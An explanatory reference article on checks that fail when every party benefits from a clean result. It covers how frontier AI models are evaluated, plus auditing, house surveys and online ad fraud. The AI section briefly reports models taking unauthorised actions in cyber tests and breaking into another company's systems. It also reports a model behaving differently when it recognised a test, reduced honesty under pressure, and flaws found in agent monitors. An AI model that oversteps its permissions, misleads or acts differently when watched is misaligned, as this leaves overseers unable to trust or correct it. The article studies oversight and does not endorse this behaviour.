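# Oversight failures where every party benefits from not finding problems

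## How advanced AI models are tested, and who chooses, pays and publishes

Many products reach the public only after somebody has checked them. For example, laboratories measure car exhaust, and auditors review company accounts. Few buyers or officials could do these checks themselves, so they rely on the examiners who do. Bribery, fraud and incompetence can all spoil a check. A check can also fail without lies or bribes if the company, the examiner, the customers and the public authority would all rather hear that nothing is wrong. A "clean result" is a finding that no serious problem exists, whether or not that is true.

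Advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a recent case where people worry about this. The companies that build these models and offer them to others are called developers, and only a handful build the strongest ones. Training leaves a model with an enormous number of numerical settings, and nobody can reliably predict from these what the model will do, so developers and some outsiders test it to find out.

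### One model, from training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one example of how a model is developed. Anthropic trained the model on text from the public web, other datasets and material that other models had generated, then trained it further to behave as an assistant should. The company kept snapshots, which are copies of the model at successive stages, and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers need that version because they can learn little about what a model knows about viruses if it refuses every question about them. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released the finished model as Fable 5.1 for the general public, with extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with some of those blocks relaxed.

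The tests covered seven areas, from dangerous biology to honesty. In some, the model works through set tasks and a program scores it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the level it would consider notable. Other tests rely on people. In "red teaming", specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help and rated from 0 to 4 how much the model had added. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated its contribution 0.

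Results like these need interpretation, which Anthropic provided. It treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. It concluded that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic wrote both thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided whether the model met each threshold.

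The card does include unfavourable findings. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on an automated audit of misbehaviour. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". A developer that wanted only praise would have left these findings out, but they don't reveal flaws that Anthropic did not look for, or looked for and missed.

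Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, but it says that outside evaluators, whose job is to test models or a developer's safety practices, also inform its launch decisions. One evaluator, the research group METR, examined whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own over ten business days. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, it did not set out to verify that Anthropic had kept to its own policy thresholds or to judge the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend, so a customer who hears only that METR tested the model may assume the testing covered more than it did.

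Outside testing can still change a product before launch, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risk, received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use. OpenAI supplied an updated version on November 6 that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness SecureBio found was in a second line of defence.

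### Where the results appear, and who else tests

A system card is the document in which a developer reports tests of a model, usually at release. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Cards often include results from outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on work by the UK government's testers and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator, alongside sections on OpenAI's own work. Some evaluators also publish separately, as SecureBio did fifteen days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers now study the cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, but does not evaluate the models themselves.

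Governments also have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has been building its evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Most such bodies are scientific offices without regulatory powers. A speaker on Lawfare counted ten, of which only the EU's AI Office was a regulator.

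AISI and CAISI test unreleased models because companies allow it, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) stresses. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly run the tests that would have verified the final version. Companies can also stop giving permission. In one set of cyber tests, for which it had deliberately opened internet access and disabled safeguards, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Ticong found no stated reason for the change.

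A test just before release also misses whatever a company does with a model while it is still private. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. One response is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so they can examine its internal systems and talk to its staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first trial to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems.

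Both companies' chief executives have since promised to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI named four organisations in November, though researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was much narrower than an employee's. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, expects evaluators with desks and badges at a company to come to share its outlook.

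### What each party decides, and who sets the terms

The developer uses the test results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. The evaluator decides what to look for within the access it has, how strongly to word its findings, and whether to put its name to the report. The customer, such as a bank or a software firm, uses the results to decide whether to adopt the model and what to trust it with.

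The public authority decides whether to restrict a model, write new rules or do nothing. A review can lead to restrictions, as when Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a US government review. But Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that US officials were discussing an option for wider vetting in which an unfavourable review would not necessarily have kept a model off the market.

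Evaluators need data, logs and access to the model, all of which the developer holds. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. Customers rarely have the information to run proper tests themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on private information.

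The companies' own policies give them discretion over outside evaluation. Anthropic promises it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible", once OpenAI has judged that a release warrants deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's policy 25% on whether third parties would replicate the company's tests.

### Who runs the tests and who funds them

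*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, listed all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and identified the organisation behind each one and the funders of that work. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations (roughly 353) internally.

Developers' cards name few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in different developers' cards. In some cases, a developer funds an evaluator that helps test its models. Researchers found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recurs across the evaluators. Some repetition would occur by chance in any field with few funders, but the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

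The 68% is a share of the number of evaluations, so a quick automatic benchmark counts as much as weeks of expert work. The 519 evaluations include only those that developers chose to cite, so any test that a developer ran or commissioned but left off the card is missing.

The map is also limited to ties that evaluators and funders have made public, so it may miss private donations and consulting contracts. A list of grants would also miss some disclosed interests. For example, Epoch AI's *Support us* commits the research group to disclosing industry sponsorship, and also mentions that the group invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. It is hard to say how the missing ties would change the results. Outside evaluators would be less independent than they appear if companies were secretly funding them, but the funding would be less concentrated than it appears if many small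 donors were unlisted.

A good deal of outside testing depends on the funding decisions of a few organisations. This does not show that anyone is lenient, since a foundation that worries about AI may well want its grantees to find problems.

### The company-pays model and the missed problem

In financial auditing and several other fields, the firm under examination chooses and pays its examiner. This is the company-pays model, called issuer-pays in credit ratings because the company that issues a bond buys the rating. The arrangement is practical because the company has the documents and wants the certificate, and taxpayers do not have to fund the work. But an examiner who displeases a client may lose the next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites Enron, the energy company whose failure destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions, as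 a warning about financial dependence. It also calls philanthropy, the main substitute so far, unpredictable and insufficient.

AI testing only partly fits the company-pays model. Some evaluators charge the developer, while others work unpaid, as METR does in its tests of the Claude models. Kalkar and colleagues think the developer sets the terms either way. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, but it will want the developer to give it access to the next model.

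How much this matters depends on whether anyone would notice a bad check. An examiner can raise a false alarm by reporting a flaw that does not exist, or miss a serious flaw that does. A false alarm can delay a launch or lose a sale, so the developer has a strong reason to recheck the finding. It also has the model and the staff to do so, and will object if the finding is wrong. A missed problem prompts no such review, because the report looks just like a report on a sound model. The error surfaces only if the flaw later causes harm that somebody notices and traces back to it.

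A hypothetical example shows how far this can distort an examiner's record. Suppose that 20 models in 100 have a serious flaw, and that a lax examiner catches 10 of the flaws and misses 10. If one in five missed flaws comes to light, the public will know of 10 catches and 2 misses. The apparent miss rate is then 2 in 12, or 17%, although the true rate is 50%. In general, if an examiner misses a share *m* of flaws and a share *s* of those misses comes to light, the apparent miss rate is *ms* / (1 − *m* + *ms*). For any examiner who catches at least some flaws, this rate approaches zero as *s* does. A careful examiner who caught 18 of the 20 flaws would miss two, and probably neither would come to light. Anyone comparing the two examiners would therefore have only a couple of incidents per hundred models to go on.

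AI is also difficult to oversee because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card includes little about how the behaviour changed, so a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look better than it is.

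*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* quotes a statement by AISI, a government tester, that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The paper objects that development continues anyway until a third party shows a danger. This is an argument against the whole arrangement, but one can reject it and still accept that when a release goes ahead unless someone finds a problem, a great deal depends on how hard people look.

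The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, lists confirming safety claims and building confidence in them among the purposes of outside assessment. An assessment that finds no problems serves those purposes very well. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) attributes the lack of AI evaluation in the Global South to the fact that no one with power over the systems in use also has a duty to scrutinise them. The leading models are tested far more, but a duty to test doesn't necessarily make anyone want to find problems. Which of the developer, the evaluator, the customer and the public authority has a reason to look hard for them?

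## What it means for every party to gain from a clean result

People have a reason to look hard for a flaw when they would be better off knowing about it. A home buyer who learns of dry rot before the sale can walk away or offer less. In the opposite situation, which this reference calls a shared interest in a clean result, every party able to look for problems gains more from a clean result than from a true bad one. Four conditions define it:

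- Each party able to look gains from a clean result. What counts is what the party expects at the time of the check, even if it comes to regret the result later.
- The harm from a missed problem falls on other people, or comes after the parties have collected their gains.
- A missed problem is hard to trace to whoever missed it.
- Outsiders cannot look for themselves, usually because they lack access or expertise.

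If only the first condition held, the problem would probably not last. Customers would soon suffer from the flaw and complain, or a journalist would find it. The other three conditions allow a preference for good news to persist without consequences. All four are matters of degree, so a market can come close to meeting the definition.

### How it differs from collusion, capture and error

Bribery and collusion need a deal. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, final version 1986) models such deals with a principal who wants information, a supervisor who can obtain it, and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment, she can give the engineer a flat wage, so that he gains nothing by lying, and pay the worker less when the engineer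 reports many faults. But if the worker and the engineer can trade favours in secret, they do best by reporting few faults and sharing the extra pay. The report is then worthless, so the owner might as well not employ an engineer.

Tirole's engineer has seen the faults and hides them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a case in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, so the supervisor has no findings to hide. This is closer to a case where every party gains from a clean result, but it still requires a secret payment, and the principal still wants the truth. When every party gains, no payment or agreement is needed.

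The right remedy depends on whether the parties have made a deal. Tirole argues that long relationships help people keep up hidden deals, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Replacing the engineer with a stranger could break up a deal, but if there was never a deal, the stranger will have the same incentives to go easy as the engineer did.

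In regulatory capture, an industry gains control over the authority that should restrain it, which usually takes effort. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2000 to limit the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited. The big accounting firms lobbied hard and gave more money to the political parties, members of Congress pressured the Commission, and the final rule let the consulting continue as long as companies disclosed the fees. An authority that itself gains from a clean result doesn't need to be persuaded this way. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses "evaluator capture" for the risk that an evaluator becomes less informative because its revenue depends on the companies it tests. This can happen even when customers and officials still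 want the truth.

Honest error is also different, because an examiner who misses a flaw through bad luck or a poor instrument would want a better instrument, while one who gains from clean results has little reason to buy it.

Oversight failures in which every party gains from a clean result are hardest to distinguish from ordinary conflicts of interest, in which at least one party able to check still wants the truth. Company managers may want an auditor who approves everything, but an investor about to buy the shares wants to know whether the profits are real.

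### Two ways to pay for a house survey

A home buyer who pays for a survey chooses the examiner and has to live with any damp the examiner misses. This is about as far as a check can get from one where every party gains from a clean result, but it doesn't guarantee a good check. Scottish buyers used to arrange their own surveys, and the Law Society of Scotland's *Opportunity lost* cites a finding that 90% to 95% of them commissioned only a valuation. Many then discovered after moving in that their homes needed large repairs. The buyers wanted to know about such problems, but the price of a survey put them off, partly because, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Briefing for the Citizen Participation and Public Petitions Committee on petition PE1957*, several buyers would bid for the same house and those who lost had wasted the money.

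Scotland requires most home sellers to provide a survey, and sellers want it to mention as few repairs as possible. The Scottish Government's *Research to Inform the Five Year Review of the Home Report* (2015) found that estate agents pressed surveyors to reconsider their ratings of needed repairs and saw this as a normal part of business. One group of agents said surveyors would not lie about dry rot but were "malleable on the categories". Some sellers hired several surveyors and used the most flattering report, though agents and surveyors thought this had become less common.

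Even so, a seller-paid survey is an ordinary conflict of interest. The buyer wants to know about the dry rot, will suffer from it fairly soon, and can send in another surveyor before signing. The buyer can also claim damages if the surveyor was careless or biased and the house was worth materially less than the report stated. In *Comino Properties Ltd against DHKK Ltd* (Edinburgh Sheriff Court, 2025), a company sought £70,000 and £74,718 over the survey that came with a property it had bought in 2022. Seller-paid surveys also put some buyers off. Among buyers who had rejected a property because of its Home Report, 85% told the Scottish Government's researchers that the survey had helped them decide.

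In the same research, surveyors and other professionals said that surveyors wrote in bland, neutral language to protect themselves from claims. Many thought this language helped sellers by playing down defects. The evidence comes from interviews and focus groups, and nobody compared the reports with the houses, but it suggests that the threat of a penalty can make an examiner vaguer instead of more thorough.

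The UK government's *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* (2026) would require sellers in other parts of the UK to supply a condition report before listing a home. Some consultation respondents worried that buyers would not trust the information. Such distrust adds cost, but it also means that somebody keeps checking the information.

With a different sort of buyer, everyone involved in the seller-paid survey could want a clean result. Suppose the buyer plans to resell within a month, the lender plans to sell the loan to investors, and local officials want a lively housing market. None of them would want a report of dry rot. If the eventual owner cannot inspect the house and cannot work out years later which surveyor should have noticed the rot, all four conditions hold.

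### When looking harder pays

A simple model shows how these incentives combine for the examiner. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. An examiner has finished the routine checks and is deciding whether to spend a further amount *c* on looking harder. There is a chance *q* that the product has a serious flaw, and the extra effort raises the chance of finding it by *d*. An examiner who finds the flaw reports it, receives a reward *R* and loses business worth *F*. But the examiner also avoids the risk that comes with a miss: a chance *t* that somebody traces the miss back, which would bring a penalty *L*. Extra effort therefore pays when

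*q* × *d* × (*R* − *F* + *t* × *L*) > *c*

Suppose one product in ten has a serious flaw (*q* = 0.1) and extra effort adds 50 percentage points to the chance of finding it (*d* = 0.5). The work costs $20,000, finding a flaw earns no reward, and reporting one loses the examiner $2 million of business. A missed flaw has a 5% chance of being traced, and the penalty if it is traced is $10 million. The sum in brackets is then −$1.5 million, and multiplying it by *q* × *d* (0.05) gives an expected return of −$75,000.

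That is the return before the examiner has paid for the work, so looking harder would lose money even if it were free. The expected loss comes from finding something. If reporting a flaw lost the examiner no business, the same effort would return $25,000, which is more than it costs. With the $2 million in business still at stake, looking harder would be worthwhile if the reward for finding a flaw exceeded $1.9 million, the chance of tracing a miss rose from 5% to above 24%, or the penalty for a miss exceeded $48 million.

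Nobody lies in this model. The examiner reports every flaw it finds, so it can avoid losing the client only by finding fewer. A dishonest examiner could look for flaws without losing the client, because it could hide any it found.

For an AI evaluator, *F* can include lost access to a developer's models, and Brundage and colleagues recognise that even independent auditors face this pressure. Protecting the examiner from lost business is not always enough. In the example with no business at stake, extra effort is no longer worthwhile for the examiner once fewer than 8% of products have a serious flaw, so an examiner who looks for rare disasters needs a larger reward or a larger penalty.

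The model leaves out false alarms. It also treats the examiner as someone who weighs gains and losses, which is probably its least realistic feature. Professional pride could count as part of *R*, and may be a large part for many examiners.

### Leniency without dishonesty

Moore and colleagues reviewed research on auditing and judgement in general, and concluded that most professionals with a conflict of interest don't notice that it slants their conclusions. People who want a particular answer focus on the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. This matters for auditors, who mostly accept or reject accounts that the client has prepared.

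Small concessions can also add up. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The client goes slightly further the next year, and objecting would now call the auditor's earlier decision into question. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are covering up their past practices together. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. If they are right, a search for corrupt individuals will usually start too late, after years of sincere misjudgement.

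Some experimental evidence supports the claim about sincerity. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The cases were hypothetical, the gap is modest, and a related difference in how the auditors valued the items was not statistically significant. But the auditors had no real client to please and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", so a real client might well have had a bigger effect.

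In a second experiment, the volunteers acted as advisers, not auditors, to either the buyer or the seller of a company. Each then gave the researchers a private valuation, which earned extra money only if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Those paid a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those whose pay depended on their client's result.

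This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix checks by changing how examiners are paid. In the effort model, an examiner with no business to lose looks harder, but in the experiment, people with nothing to gain from their client's success still tended to favour the client, apparently because they had taken the client's side. Penalties may also work less well than the formula implies, since people who sincerely believe they were thorough won't expect a penalty. Nobody knows how far these results apply to people who test AI models. Kalkar and colleagues list the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgement among the questions that still need research.

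### How denial spreads through a group

These experiments concern individuals, but a shared interest in a clean result involves several parties at once, and each can see how the others behave. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models a group of people who work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. If the news is bad, each person can accept it, or can ignore it or explain it away. Denial feels better for a while, because people enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure. But it has a cost, because people in denial go on putting effort into a project that they ought to drop. Each person's final payoff is

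θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

where θ is the value of the project and α is the weight on the person's own effort.

The effect of denial after bad news depends on whether θ is still above zero. If it is, the project is still worth something to the group, and colleagues who carry on regardless benefit everyone. This makes the truth easier to bear, so denial by some people makes others less likely to deny it. If θ is negative, each colleague who carries on adds to everyone's losses. The more people are in denial, the more painful the truth becomes and the more tempting it is to ignore. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

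It follows that the same group, with the same facts, can settle into either realism or denial. This can happen, for people who care about hope to an intermediate degree, when

(1 − *p*) × (θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α) × (−θ<sub>L</sub>)

where *p* is the chance of good news, and θ<sub>H</sub> and θ<sub>L</sub> are the project's values after good and bad news. For example, let good news have a 90% chance, and let the project be worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad. The left side is 0.2. If the others' efforts have a weight of one half, the right side is 0.5, and both realism and denial can sustain themselves. If their weight is only a tenth, the right side is 0.1, and the group no longer has two stable ways of seeing the same facts.

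On this account, the risk is greatest for new and complex technologies that usually pay off but could end in disaster, and for groups whose members cannot easily leave. Bénabou also analyses people who avoid information before it reaches them. This avoidance spreads when one person's ignorance increases the risks that others bear. An examiner who doesn't look for problems is more like these people than like those who deny news that everyone has already heard.

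Bénabou cites some evidence that people in such groups believe their own good news. Before the 2008 financial crisis, managers who worked on packaging mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the top of the market than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries. They would probably not have done so if they had privately expected a crash. Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market, and he relies on case studies and official inquiries for evidence at that level.

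People in his model share in the losses, whereas in the definition above the harm falls on others or comes later. The model implies that even parties who will suffer from a flaw may refuse to see it. But it applies less when outsiders bear all of the harm, because the parties then have little to dread and so little need for denial. The mechanism should therefore matter most for people whose own savings or careers depend on the product, such as a company's staff.

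### The general argument, and the case for reputation

The argument can now be stated in full:

1. A product may have a serious flaw, and an examiner can search for it more or less hard without outsiders noticing the difference.
2. Every party able to look gains more from a clean result than from a true bad one.
3. The harm from a missed problem falls on others or comes later, so it does not cancel that gain.
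4. People seldom trace a missed problem to whoever missed it, so the expected penalty is smaller than the expected loss from reporting it.
5. Outsiders cannot look for themselves.
6. People search less hard for what they would rather not find, whether or not they intend to.
7. Therefore, checks miss more serious flaws than they would if some party able to look wanted the truth, even if nobody lies.

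The conclusion is a comparison, so any particular product could be sound without contradicting it. A long run of clean results can't refute it, because careful checks of good products would produce the same results. The argument can fail if one of its premises is false, and a single capable party who wants problems found would make the second premise false.

Reputation is the best reason to doubt that the premises could all hold at once for long. An examiner's approval is worth paying for only if people believe it. One scandal could lose the examiner all its clients, so an examiner with many clients should be willing to offend one of them. In the effort model, reputation makes *L* far larger than any fine. A penalty of $48 million was enough to make effort worthwhile in the example, and a large audit firm's reputation is worth much more than that.

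Moore and colleagues accept that accounting firms care about their reputations, but doubt that the distant and uncertain threat of losing them can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client. They add that the firm and the individual have different interests. A firm may be able to lose any one client even when the career of the partner in charge depends on keeping that client. If reputation were decisive, large audit firms should resist pressure better than small ones, but the studies Moore and colleagues reviewed were inconclusive. Arthur Andersen had a great deal of reputation to lose and an internal group to enforce its standards, but its leaders overruled that group on Enron, and the firm did not survive the scandal. One collapse doesn't show whether reputation usually works, since fear of the same fate may have kept many other auditors honest.

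An examiner's reputation also suffers only if its misses come to light, so even an enormous penalty deters little when detection is very unlikely. Investors who fear losing money will favour an examiner known for strictness, but customers who would rather have the certificate than the truth will favour a lenient one, and a strict reputation will then lose the examiner business. The objection therefore depends largely on what customers want. Advertisers are a useful test because they pay when fraudsters fake the audience for an online ad.

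## Ad fraud and buyers who prefer not to know

The people who spend a company's online advertising budget may prefer not to check whether software generated the views. The company itself ought to be strict about this, because it wastes its money on such views.

### How a fake visit earns money

The company usually gives its budget to an agency, which buys space through ad networks and exchanges. These place ads on websites and apps, called publishers. Vratonjic, Manshaei and colleagues describe the usual sequence in *ISPs and Ad Networks Against Botnet Ad Fraud*. While a web page loads, the user's browser contacts the ad network's server, which picks an ad and sends it. If the user clicks the ad, the advertiser owes the network a fee, and the network passes part of it to the publisher.

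Advertisers can pay per click, per thousand views, or per action, such as a purchase or an app installation. Publishers can fake all three. *Online Advertising Fraud* (Daswani, Mysen and colleagues, 2008), a chapter by Google staff, calculates that someone who clicks on an ad every ten seconds, at ten cents a click, would make $36 an hour if nobody stopped them. Using software to click cost less than clicking by hand, since fraudsters could rent infected computers for a few cents each per week.

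A publisher can profit from fake visitors without running the software itself. According to Digiday's *The perverse incentives that underpin ad fraud*, written around 2013, many publishers bought visitors cheaply from outside suppliers and did little to check them. In a hypothetical case, a publisher buys 1,000 visits for $5 and shows each visitor five ads. At $2 per thousand views, the 5,000 views bring in $10, so the publisher makes a $5 profit whether the visitors are people or software.

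### Who gains when fake views count as real

Ad networks and exchanges take a share of each sale, so they earn more when there are more views to sell. Policing the traffic costs them money and makes their business look smaller, which is awkward for a firm that hopes to sell itself or go public. A former publishing executive told Digiday that he had knowingly bought fake traffic. When one of his partners asked why almost all of his visitors used the same operating system, he had no good answer and took the question as a hint that the partner knew the traffic was fake. Agencies also stood to lose volume and revenue if the fake traffic disappeared.

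The advertiser's own marketing staff can also gain, because their employer judges them by the same numbers. John Battelle, who led an industry task force on fake traffic, told Digiday that buyers had privately admitted knowing about the fraud. But if they cut out the traffic, he said, "their campaign performance goes down".

Suppose a marketing manager has $1 million and buys 200 million views at $5 per thousand, of which 20% are fake. She could move to publishers that have only human visitors and charge $6.25 per thousand. Her budget would buy 160 million views, so the ads would reach as many people as before. But her report would show 20% fewer views, each at a 25% higher price. She would have to explain to her boss why the campaign seemed to have got worse, and perhaps why nobody had noticed the problem last year.

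Fake traffic costs the company's owners money, but they rarely examine the traffic themselves. The people who can examine it are the staff, agency and network the company pays, and all of them may prefer to find nothing wrong.

This depends on how the company measures success. A manager whose bonus depends on sales would be glad to drop an audience that never buys anything. Battelle was also passing on private conversations, so it is hard to say how many buyers thought this way.

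### Does an ad network want to fight fraud?

Chen, Kumar and Ray (2026), in *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, model a single ad network, its publishers and its advertisers. Some publishers are honest and others add fake traffic, and the network can only partly tell them apart. The game has three stages:

1. The network decides how strict to make its fraud filter and how much to pay publishers.
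2. Honest publishers decide whether to join, and dishonest ones decide how much fake traffic to produce.
3. Advertisers adjust what they will pay to the share of the traffic that is real.

A dishonest publisher does best by producing this amount of fake traffic:

*x* = *p* × (1 − *s* × (1 + *w*)) / 2*c*

Here *p* is the pay per view or click, *s* is the share of fakes that the filter catches, *w* is the penalty for each fake caught (as a fraction of the pay), and *c* reflects the cost of making fakes. Fraud increases with pay and decreases as the filter catches more fakes. With a penalty of 5%, the filter would have to catch about 95% of fakes to stop the fraud altogether.

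In the basic version of the model, the network can't profit by billing for fake views. Advertisers know the overall share of real traffic and lower their price to match, so their total payment depends only on the number of real views. The network still filters less strictly than it could, because a strict filter also rejects real traffic. Honest publishers then lose income, and some leave.

In a numerical example from Chen and colleagues, an ad network with a good filter catches 76% of the fake traffic from publishers it has classed as honest, while rejecting about 25% of their real traffic. With a weaker filter and everything else unchanged, catching the same share of fakes would mean rejecting about 48% of the real traffic, so the network does best not to filter those publishers at all. Any dishonest publisher it has wrongly classed as honest then produces about three times as much fake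 traffic as before, yet the network's profit is only 4% lower than with the good filter. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows how a network could have little reason to pay for a better filter even when fraud brings it no extra revenue.

Banning bad publishers can also backfire. In George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug*, Chen explains that an ad network with fewer fraudsters may relax its filter, which encourages the rest to commit much more fraud.

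Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, had concluded that networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Their model also has publishers, networks and advertisers, but the networks compete. Weis, who worked at Google, said in a talk on the model that better filtering gives a network an advantage. According to the summary of their work in *Clicktok* (2019), a paper on detecting fake clicks, a clean network attracts more advertisers.

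Much of the difference comes from competition. A network with rivals loses advertisers if its traffic is worse than theirs, while the single network in the newer model only has to accept a lower price. The two papers also address different questions. Chen and colleagues ask how strictly a network will use the filter it has, given the real traffic it would lose, and they don't deny that it gains from better filtering.

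In Chen and colleagues' model, the network and the publishers earn more when advertisers overvalue the traffic, so they have a reason to keep advertisers optimistic. Competition favors the cleaner network only if advertisers notice which one it is and care enough to move. Both models treat the advertiser as a single party that wants real customers, and leave out the marketing manager whose report would look worse after the move. Mungamuru and Weis's conclusion is therefore weakest where the buyer's staff also benefit when no fraud is found.

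### What Uber found when it stopped paying

In 2017, Uber was spending nearly $150 million a year on ads to attract riders. Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* retells a podcast interview with Kevin Frisch, who ran this advertising. Frisch thought he had cancelled Uber's ads on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, but campaigners complained that they were still appearing there. He cut off every ad network that might be responsible, about 10% of the budget, and the number of new riders did not fall. His team then examined the detailed records and found tiny apps taking credit for implausible numbers of installations of Uber's app.

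Uber eventually turned off about $100 million of its annual ad spending and saw "basically" no change in the number of rider app installations. Many installations that had appeared to come from ads now appeared to come from people finding Uber on their own.

Those people were real. Uber paid only when someone took a first trip, which should have made fraud difficult. But some apps ran in the background on people's phones, detected when someone was searching for Uber, and sent a fake ad click so that the ad network could claim the fee for a customer who was already looking for Uber. Paying for results instead of views had not solved the problem, because Uber still relied on others to report what had caused the results.

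Frisch's figures are rough, and he mentions no comparison group. The figures also don't show that $100 million went to fraudsters, since genuine ads that persuade nobody would produce the same pattern. Uber's lawsuits involved smaller sums. AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware* reports that Uber accused one network, Phunware, of a scheme that cost Uber $17 million. Uber alleged that two Phunware employees had investigated and found that most of the installations credited to Phunware were fraudulent, and that Phunware's chief executive said stopping "would be professional suicide". If the allegations are true, Phunware simply deceived Uber.

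No routine check had found the problem at Uber, and a political complaint led to its discovery. The head of the marketing team then pursued it, even though Uber was already losing riders to a boycott and the cuts were unpopular. So people in his position can choose to look, but he advised other companies not to expect their agency or their own team to do it.

### Verification firms, and scam ads on Meta

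Many advertisers hire verification firms to check that their ads reach people. In March 2025, the research firm Adalytics reported that ads from these firms' clients had reached bots, including ones that identified themselves as bots. Adalytics used records from known automated crawlers, such as one that loads web pages for an archive, so it knew that a bot had received every ad in those records.

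DoubleVerify, one of the verification firms, called Adalytics's report misleading and later sued the company. DoubleVerify said it removes bot views from the count after an ad has run, so that its clients do not pay for them. This is a serious objection, because advertisers do not necessarily pay for every ad served to a bot. An advertiser therefore needs the final bills, as well as a record of where the ads appeared, to know whether the checking worked.

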